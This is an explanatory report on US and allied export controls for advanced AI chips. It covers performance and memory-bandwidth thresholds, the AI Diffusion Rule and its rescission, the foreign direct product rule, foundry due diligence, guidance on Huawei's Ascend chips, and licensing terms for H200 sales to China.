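TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but not how fast it fetches data from memory. For some work, memory speed matters more. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, yet IFP found that it was 20 percent faster at inference (running a trained model).

A rough calculation shows why the H20 can generate text faster than the H100. A language model produces text one token, or piece of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip must read essentially all of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, so it can read the weights in 17.5 milliseconds. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second and takes 20.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the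 time per token depends mainly on how fast the chip reads memory. The H20 is therefore about 1.2 times as fast, the ratio of the two memory speeds.

The H20's advantage depends on how busy the chip is. An operator can serve several users with a single pass through the weights, which adds arithmetic but little reading from memory. In this simplified model, the H100 overtakes the H20 once a chip handles more than about 44 requests at once. The H100 is also much faster at processing a long prompt and at most training. IFP's 20 percent figure therefore describes the work that suits the H20 best. Long conversations make memory matter more, which favors the H20, because the chip must also store and reread what it has already processed.

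The choice of measure greatly affects how one judges a large sale. IFP reported in 2025 that three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. That order is equivalent to roughly 195,000 H100s in calculating speed, but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth.

Developers now also use inference to build models. IFP points out that they use it to generate synthetic training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and learns from the successful attempts. Newer models also spend more computing time reasoning before they answer. A test designed mainly for training has therefore become a poorer guide to what a chip can contribute.

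Since December 2024, ECCN 3A090.c has controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. It covers stacks of memory chips that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter, but excludes memory that shares a package with a processor if the product's main function is processing. A Chinese chipmaker could therefore buy the memory alone only from a seller with a license, while a Chinese cloud company could get similar memory inside an H20.

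IFP proposed either controlling data center chips packaged with such memory or adding memory bandwidth to the parameters in 3A090. The second option would be easier to adjust as chips improve. Nvidia could design chips to stay under that limit too, but a chip that was slow at both calculating and reading memory would be worth much less to a buyer.

In April 2025, BIS required a license for the H20 by letter instead of adding memory bandwidth to the thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which still omit it. Bandwidth now affects how BIS reviews some license applications. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips like the H200 only if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

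### When the factory cannot check

The designer of a chip knows its TPP, but the factory that makes it may not. According to IFP, Huawei exploited this gap by using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

In January 2025, BIS responded by requiring chip factories and chip packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. They cannot overcome this presumption with the customer's assurance alone.

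One way to overcome it is a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as authorized. Another is a transistor count, which the factory can estimate from the die size and manufacturing process. A finished chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) can qualify if the factory packages it outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or if an approved company packages it. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

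BIS planned to make applying for approval a condition for authorized designers from April 13, 2026, but postponed the deadline a few days beforehand (BIS, 2026). The November 2026 rule then narrowed the other ways to overcome the presumption for some unapproved designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Also in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control advanced chips worldwide with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to send chips and computers under 3A090.a and 4A090.a to any country, but relaxed this requirement to different degrees for three tiers of countries.

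The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally receive chips without a license. The third tier consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS kept a presumption of denial. Nearly all other countries, including India, Switzerland and Malaysia, were in the second tier. Each had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Data center operators that met security requirements could apply for authorizations outside the quota. A buyer could also obtain up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

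The rule also created ECCN 4E091 to control model weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, so a country could bypass the chip controls by obtaining a trained model. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which would take a single H100 about 3,200 years at full speed. It applied only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, because a license requirement could do little to restrict weights that anyone can download.

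BIS wanted to limit what adversaries could obtain and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Quotas made some sense because chips in a third country can be smuggled onward or rented to a Chinese company. But the quotas also restricted buyers with no connection to China. Chip companies and several foreign governments objected.

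The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, according to GAO. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. In the meantime, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

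### A rule on the books that BIS would not enforce

The announcement did not change the text of the EAR. For the next 18 months, the regulations still required a license to send an H100 almost anywhere, but the agency in charge of them had promised not to enforce that requirement.

Suppose the Texas company had shipped its server to Malaysia in December 2025. The regulations in force required a license, but BIS had indicated that it would not penalize the company for following the practice from before the Diffusion Rule, when a shipment to Malaysia usually did not need one. A later prosecution would have been difficult because the company could have answered that it relied on the government's public statement. But that statement was not a license, and federal law generally allows five years to seek penalties, long enough for a new administration to take a different view. The statement also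 did not bind the company's bank or insurer, whose contracts might require it to comply with every export regulation.

Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. It was also unclear whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide that question in November 2025. A lawsuit was unlikely to settle it, because section 4821 removes APA review.

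The worst confusion was about a license requirement that predated the Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company itself was elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6. Holland & Knight (2026) report that when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it received questions about whether the requirement still applied.

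If the 2023 license requirement had lapsed, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could have bought H100s without a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS guidance confirmed the requirement still applied. BIS issued that guidance on May 31, 2026, more than a year after its announcement about the Diffusion Rule. This was the more natural reading, because the requirement had never left the regulations and BIS had given no sign of wanting to abolish it. Still, a seller could fairly object that the only provision then containing the requirement came from the Diffusion Rule.

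BIS could have ended the uncertainty sooner by publishing a rescission. It sent a rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came on November 19 in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced the remote access control.

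That rule removed the worldwide license requirement, most of the new license exceptions and the separate control list entry for model weights. Exporters no longer need a license to ship H100s to Switzerland unless something other than the destination requires one, but they do need one for Malaysia because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high.

BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule. One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies move controlled items through the supply chain while they develop and make chips. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which applies the EAR to chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment.

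## Chips made abroad and the laws of other countries

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Many then go to server factories elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. BIS can require a license for such a chip only if it is "subject to the EAR", meaning it falls within the bureau's jurisdiction. Even then, not every sale needs a license.

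Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, even goods passing through on their way between two other countries. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item abroad is also subject to the EAR if it is of US origin, contains more than a minimal share of controlled US content, or was made with certain US technology.

### US origin and US content

An item of US origin stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. If TSMC makes an advanced chip at its factory in Arizona and a German company buys it, the company needs a BIS license to resell it to China, even years later. The EAR do not define US origin in detail, but exporters generally go by where the factory is, not where the designers work. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia therefore normally counts as foreign-made.

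A foreign-made product can be subject to the EAR because of the American parts or software inside it. Under the de minimis rule, the product is covered when controlled US-origin content exceeds 25 percent of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. Content generally counts as controlled if it would need a license to go to the same destination by itself.

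Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds a $200,000 server with $40,000 of American parts that would need a license for export to either Iran or China. The US share is 20 percent, so the server is subject to the EAR if it goes to Iran but not, under this rule, if it goes to China. The company does the calculation itself and must keep a record of its method. AI servers often stay below the limit because AI chips make up most of their value, and chips that come from Taiwan don't count as US-origin content.

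BIS has abolished the minimum for some products. For example, any US content is enough to bring certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, under US controls if a factory will use them to make the most advanced chips. BIS drops this rule when the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024. The November 2026 rule on data centers also disregards the percentages. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers a controlled American item even after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign product, if the seller knows of the prohibited use.

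### The foreign direct product rule

Unlike the de minimis rule, which depends on what a product contains, the foreign direct product rule depends on how the product was made. The US government adopted an early version in 1959. The rule became important for chips in 2020, when BIS used it to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. The EAR now contain separate versions for Russia, Iran, supercomputers and some companies on the Entity List, among others. The version for advanced computing is 15 CFR 734.9(h).

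Suppose a Taiwanese company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000, has TSMC make it and sells it to a data center operator in Malaysia. No American company takes part, and the chip never enters the United States. Three conditions determine whether it is subject to the EAR.

The first concerns the type of product. The rule covers chips and computers under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" entries and some of the technology for making them. This chip has a TPP above 4,800, so it falls under 3A090.a.

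The second condition is a link to US technology, which can take either of two forms:

- The chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. A direct product is the immediate result of using the technology or software. American chip design software could supply this link.
- The chip comes from a factory, or a "major component" of a factory, that is itself the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

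An advanced factory uses hundreds of machines, and just one is enough to meet the condition if it is, for example, an American machine for etching silicon or a machine that a Japanese company built with listed American technology. BIS wrote in 2025 that it is extremely hard to make a chip that exceeds the control thresholds without US technology, software and tools. TSMC's factories use a great deal of American equipment, so this chip meets the condition.

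The third condition is that the seller knows the chip is going to "any location worldwide", or into a product bound for any location, unless that product is EAR99. A seller always knows its chip is going to some location, so almost every sale meets this condition.

The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, and the Taiwanese company needs a license to ship it to Malaysia, just as the seller in Texas did. If the buyer were in Germany, the chip would still be subject to the EAR, but shipping it there would not by itself require a license.

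The third condition used to exclude much more. In 2022, the rule covered only chips with a connection to China. BIS extended both the rule and the license requirement in 2023, but the sale to Malaysia would still have fallen outside the rule unless the operator had a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The new controls depend on the worldwide scope that BIS kept from the AI Diffusion Rule, because a license requirement for Malaysia that applied only to chips shipped from the United States would not cover chips shipped there directly from Taiwan.

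A distributor that buys chips from another company may not know which machines made them. BIS offers a model certificate in which the supplier states whether an item would be subject to the EAR under one of these rules. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS warns that a careful company should make other checks too. BIS can also notify a company directly that a particular foreign-made item is subject to the EAR.

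### What a foundry must presume

BIS at first relied on a warning sign to help foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, recognize controlled chips. From 2023, a foundry had to make inquiries if a product combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors. But BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the thresholds in 3A090, and that customers could hide a chip's performance. A customer's contract might bar the foundry from examining the design file, or the customer might have another company package several of the dies into a more powerful product.

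The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 relied on the production process and the transistor count, both of which manufacturers can check. Under the rule, "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits" are presumed to be data center chips under 3A090.a. These are, broadly, processors made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one. Companies also use such processes to make chips for phones, cars and network equipment, so the presumption covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

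A foundry could rebut the presumption in three ways:

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| a | An approved or authorized designer | The designer attests that the chip is below the relevant performance threshold |
| b | The foundry | It packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit |
| c | An approved packaging company | It packages the chip and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit |

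BIS vets designers with help from other agencies and publishes a list of those it approves. Authorized status is an interim arrangement for designers that meet set criteria. After the current application period ends on December 31, 2026, authorized status will last only 180 days from the date a designer applies for approval. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the rule also imposes extra due diligence and quarterly reporting for authorized designers.

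Routes b and c helped small companies that had neither status. The November 2026 rule closed both routes to designers in destinations for which advanced chips require a license, such as China and Singapore, and to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. This account comes from *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade newspaper *Electronic Times*. The report explains that the US government wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that each stayed under the transistor limit.

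For example, a small Singaporean firm might design a 12-nanometer car chip with 5 billion transistors. In October 2026, TSMC could package the chip, confirm the transistor count and send it to Singapore without a license. Now TSMC must treat it as an AI chip unless the firm is approved or authorized, even though both companies can see that it isn't one. The change will probably make evasion harder but also burden honest designers whose chips are nowhere near the thresholds. South Korean manufacturers may lose business too, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

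The rest of the November rule partly offsets this. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two January 2025 rules as working together. The Diffusion Rule's license requirement applied worldwide, so a foundry that could not rebut the presumption needed a license for almost any shipment. With that requirement gone, the presumption matters mainly for shipments to destinations and buyers that are still restricted.

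### Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS's broadest claim concerns chips that Chinese companies design themselves. On May 13, 2025, the day it announced it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on advanced Chinese chips that named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D AI processors. BIS first declared in a press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them.

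BIS reasons in the guidance that a chip that meets 3A090 was probably designed with American software, made on machines that depend on American technology, or both. If so, the chip is subject to the EAR even when a Chinese factory made it for a Chinese company. Section 734.9(h) also covers technology that a company based in a D:5 country develops for producing a chip, so Huawei may have needed a license to send its design to the factory. The factory may have needed another to send back the finished chips. BIS presumes that Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, did not have these licenses.

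A rule called General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, transport, finance or service an item that is subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A Malaysian data center that runs Ascend processors could therefore break US law without dealing with any American company. BIS advised companies to confirm with their suppliers that the necessary licenses exist. It said it would not take action against those who obtain a chip only to test its capabilities.

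This document is guidance, so it creates no new prohibition. Its main legal effect may be on proving knowledge, because a company that has read it can hardly argue later that it had no reason to suspect a violation. Its weak point is the presumption that the chips were made with American technology. If Chinese factories replace their American machines and software, BIS will find it harder to show that a given chip meets section 734.9(h), and its claim of jurisdiction will cover fewer chips just as Huawei's products improve.

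China's Ministry of Commerce replied that anyone who carried out or assisted with the US measures might violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A multinational company that refuses to use Ascend chips because of the guidance therefore takes a legal risk in China.

### What other governments can control

Other governments license exports under their own laws, and companies must follow those laws as well as the EAR. The Taiwanese seller might need permission from both the US and Taiwanese governments. BIS states in the EAR that complying with the regulations does not relieve a company of its obligations under foreign law.

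| Government or group | Main instrument | AI chips | Chipmaking equipment | Power to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation 2021/821 | Some | Yes | Limited for the EU list; member states can add controls |
| Netherlands | National order alongside the EU regulation | Through the EU list | Yes, including lithography | Yes |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Some | Yes | Yes |
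| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Some | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Some | Yes | Yes, though its list mostly follows international ones |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Non-binding lists | Some | Some | No; members decide by consensus |

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is the forum in which 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. No treaty requires members to follow the lists, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. Decisions about the lists require consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. China and Taiwan are not members. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have struggled to add new technologies, and several have adopted similar controls through their own laws.

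In the EU, companies need a license from their national authority to export anything listed in Annex I of the dual-use regulation. The European Commission can update the list, but only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in international groups or treaties. In 2025, it added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement had failed to adopt controls on these items, but the Commission reasoned that enough members had committed to controlling them.

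Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission and the other members, but it does not need their consent. Under Article 10, another member can then require a license for the same item, without a vote by all 27 members, if it has told the exporter that the item may be put to a worrying use.

The Netherlands has the most important national controls because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which factories need to make the most advanced chips economically. The Dutch government has never licensed the export of one to China. In September 2023, it began to require licenses for the best of ASML's older immersion machines, and a year later it extended the requirement to less advanced models. ASML announced on January 1, 2024 that the government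 had also partly revoked an existing license for shipments to China.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the trade ministry require a license for exports of goods and technology that could endanger international peace and security. In July 2023, the ministry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list, including machines for cleaning, coating and etching silicon. The controls apply to every destination, but exporters can use simpler procedures for shipments to about 40 friendly countries. Japan adopted the controls without naming China or waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

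Taiwan has the most direct control over AI chips, since most of them are made there. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and its list of these goods largely follows the EU's. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to its own list of restricted buyers. It can also restrict exports for reasons unrelated to US policy. In September 2025, it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days.

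South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Its Foreign Trade Act covers items on the international control lists and lets the government require a license for other goods that might serve a military purpose. The government has used this power to restrict exports of more than a thousand additional types of goods to Russia and Belarus. It has been much more cautious about controlling chip exports to China, partly because Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories there.

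These laws mostly apply when something leaves the country that controls it, and none has an equivalent of section 734.9(h). The United States has used its wider rules to fill gaps that its allies leave. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the EAR to certain chipmaking machines made abroad. Such a machine may be covered merely because it contains a chip from a factory that relies on US technology, and nearly all modern machines contain one. BIS exempted shipments from about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The exemption gives allies a reason to write their own controls, and the MATCH Act, a proposal in Congress, would increase the pressure on them to do so.

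### Objections to the reach of US law

International law generally allows a state to regulate what people do on its territory and what its own nationals do abroad. A state may also regulate some foreign conduct that threatens its security or has substantial effects at home, though governments disagree about how far this power extends. A chip sale from one foreign company in Taiwan to another in Malaysia takes place outside the United States, so the United States must justify regulating it on the basis of its security, the sale's effects at home, or the American technology used to produce the chip.

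European governments rejected the technology argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The ban covered goods Europeans made with American technology, as well as sales by American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so their origin gave the United States no authority over the Europeans who held them. A court in The Hague ordered an American company's Dutch subsidiary to deliver its goods despite the ban. The United States lifted the ban that November.

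The United States replies that a country may set conditions on the use of its technology. A foundry that buys American machines knows that export rules come with them and can buy other machines if it objects. This argument is fairly convincing for TSMC, which deals directly with American suppliers. It is less convincing for a Malaysian company that buys a Huawei chip, since it never accepted any condition and may be several transactions away from the American machine. In that case the United States has to rely more on the security argument, which is stronger for a large cluster that could serve China's military than for a single server.

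The United States can also enforce the rule from home by putting a foreign company on the Entity List and cutting off its supply of American goods. This does not require sending officials into Taiwan or Malaysia, which international law would forbid without consent. It is easier to defend than fining a foreign company for a sale between two foreign countries, because a state is normally free to decide what leaves its own territory.

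Trade law has not settled the dispute. China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States answered that the controls concerned national security and that the organization could not review them. The Chinese scholars Shi and He (2026), in *US Export Controls, Extraterritorial Application of Law*, treat the reach of US rules as a challenge that calls for a Chinese response, and look to both American and Chinese law for ways to get companies off the Entity List.

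Governments in Southeast Asia have objected more to the commercial cost. BIS warned in the November rule that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US system. Singapore responded by calling itself a "trusted international business hub". *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that its government also said it does not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with US authorities.

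Malaysia has more at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two weeks after that statement, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position is almost the reverse of the rule, which exempts qualifying American companies. Even if Malaysia refuses to enforce the rule, it cannot make Nvidia or TSMC ship the chips.

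Other countries could copy the American approach. TSMC's advanced factories depend on ASML's lithography machines, so the Netherlands could adopt its own foreign direct product rule and require a license for every H100. China announced a similar measure in October 2025. Foreign companies would have needed its permission to export certain products that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare earth technology. American officials protested that China was trying to control the world's supply chains, and China suspended the measure the following month as part of a trade truce.

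## How licenses are required, granted and conditioned

Once an item is subject to the EAR, BIS decides which sales need a license and on what terms it will grant one. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China, but the company still had to apply for licenses. In late February 2026, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

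### Four separate decisions

A license requirement makes it illegal to ship an item without permission. BIS usually imposes one on every seller by amending the EAR, as it did for Malaysia in November 2026, but it can also impose one on a single company by letter.

BIS sets its license review policy separately from the license requirement, so it can relax the policy and leave the requirement in place, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. A seller who ships without applying for a license still breaks the law, even when the policy is favorable. BIS can refuse an application under case-by-case review, or grant one despite a presumption of denial.

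A license exception lets any seller who meets its terms ship without applying for a license. Some exceptions work much like a license in practice. Under Notified Advanced Computing, which BIS created in 2023, a company that wanted to send a gaming chip like the RTX 4090 to China had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. BIS can also narrow the license requirement itself, as it did in November 2026 for American companies' data centers in Malaysia.

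After BIS grants a license, the conditions bind the parties to that license. The license holder must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. An applicant's statements are similarly binding because the EAR treat them as continuing. For example, if a seller certifies that a buyer has no military customers and later learns that the buyer has gained one, the seller must tell BIS.

### How agencies review an application

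BIS has nine days to send an application to Defense, State and Energy, and those agencies have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If an agency misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

Suppose the Texas company applies to send its server to Malaysia. BIS wants to approve the sale, but Defense suspects that the operator will rent the server to a Chinese military supplier. The dispute can go through four stages:

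| Stage | Who decides | Time to appeal to this stage | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official, after hearing the agencies | No appeal needed | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days | 11 days |
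| President | The President | 5 days | No fixed limit |

These limits and the first 39 days add up to 90 days, by which time the EAR require a decision or a referral to the President. The 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant or for officials to visit the buyer, so a difficult case can take much longer.

Commerce has an initial advantage because the chair of the Operating Committee doesn't have to follow the majority. Commerce can therefore approve a sale that the other three agencies oppose, unless one of them appeals. Only an official appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate can appeal, so an objection from Defense staff can't be appealed if the department's political leaders favor the sale.

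If BIS plans to deny the license, it tells the applicant why and allows 20 days for a response. The applicant can appeal a final denial within the Commerce Department, but section 4821 makes a court challenge unlikely to succeed.

### Is-informed letters

When BIS uses section 4813(a)(15) to require a license from a single company, it can give notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The notice usually builds on an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what the exporter knows about how an item will be used. Exporters normally must work out for themselves whether such a control applies. With the notice, BIS removes this doubt by telling the company that certain sales carry too great a risk.

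In the best-known example, the government informed Nvidia on April 9, 2025, that it needed a license to send its H20 chip to China or another D:5 country, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Because the EAR separately restrict items for supercomputers in China, that concern gave BIS a basis for controlling a chip that its performance thresholds did not cover.

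Nvidia disclosed the requirement on April 15 and later took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s and components that it could no longer sell or use as planned. BIS began granting licenses for the H20 that August, though the requirement remained in force.

A letter let BIS act quickly in August 2022, when it stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China without a license about six weeks before publishing its first broad chip rule. Published rules, by contrast, often give companies time to adjust. For example, the November 2026 rule has a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster.

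Such a letter gives notice only to the company that receives it. A competitor with a similar chip can't look up the requirement in the EAR, and customers may not learn of it until a shipment fails to arrive. Nvidia had to inform its investors, but a private company might never have to disclose a letter. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether BIS treats rival companies alike. These drawbacks are easier to accept when a public rule soon follows, as in 2022. The H20 letter is harder to defend because BIS told Nvidia on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely, yet never added it to 3A090.

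Lawfare (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it required applicants to provide a long list of certifications. An application that includes neither the certifications nor a commitment to supply them before export still faces the presumption of denial.

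The H200 is well below the rule's ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is close to both ceilings, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both, with a TPP far above the ceiling and a bandwidth of 8,000.

The January policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Nvidia therefore has to bring H200s from Taiwan to the United States first, where they face a 25 percent tariff that the government announced at the same time. BIS kept the presumption of denial for direct shipments from Taiwan to China and for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Tencent therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, a difference BIS did not explain.

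#### Volume and supply

A seller may send China no more than half the amount of a product that it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures this cap by the amount of product shipped in the rule's introduction, but by total TPP in the regulation itself, which is binding. The two measures give the same result if the seller counts only one model. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send 400,000 to China by either measure. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application, so the allowance grows with American sales. The cap also discourages designs made only for China, because a product with no American shipments has no allowance.

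The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, including models other than the one it wants to export. Production for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.

This second promise is hard to make about newly manufactured H200s. TSMC makes the B300 with a closely related process, so making more H200s could mean making fewer B300s. Taken literally, the certification works best for chips that are already in stock or made with spare factory capacity. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips.

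#### Testing and screening

A laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, but it may choose a sample instead of testing every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It confirms that the chip's computing speed, memory and connections are no better than those listed in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

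The seller must also certify that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use and that no one on the Entity List is a party to the sale. Because a Chinese cloud company might rent the chips out, the seller must describe how the buyer will screen remote customers. The seller must also list any intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

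The cloud company may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not already named in the license, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a prohibited party remote access to such a model. These terms matter because a military user could benefit from the chips without possessing them.

BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That can't include much time for investigating factory capacity or a Chinese buyer's customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) more realistically warns that just collecting the information needed to apply will be burdensome for sellers.

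### Checking the conditions in China

BIS said it would routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considered appropriate. Its ability to do so depends mainly on where the evidence is.

| Condition | Main evidence | Checking after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Performance below the ceilings | US laboratory test | Unnecessary if the sample was representative |
| Volume cap | Seller's shipment records | Possible in the United States |
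| No harm to American supply | Orders and production plans | Possible in part, but nobody can be sure what a factory would otherwise have made |
| Physical security | Buyer's description | Requires a visit |
| Screening of remote users | Buyer's procedures and customer list | Requires the operator's records |
| No military or weapons use | Seller's certification | Very difficult |
| Limits on sharing trained models | Buyer's assurances | Nearly impossible |

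American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data center in China. If they get in, they can count servers and compare serial numbers with the seller's records. This could reveal that chips are missing, but not what the remaining ones have been used for, because a chip looks the same whether it is used to help design a weapon or to run a shopping assistant.

Officials would learn more from the operator's records, but an operator that wanted to hide a military customer could alter them, and the customer could rent through a front company. Trained weights are even harder to track because an employee can copy them without moving any hardware. BIS has some leverage over a buyer that wants more chips, since it can refuse the next license. But the buyer keeps the chips it already has, and they may remain useful for years.

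### What BIS has approved and what has shipped

In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used an ECRA power to publish licensing information that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some applications for the rest may still have been pending rather than refused. The figures cover December 2025 through May 2026, so they begin before the January rule and may include chips other than the H200 and MI325X.

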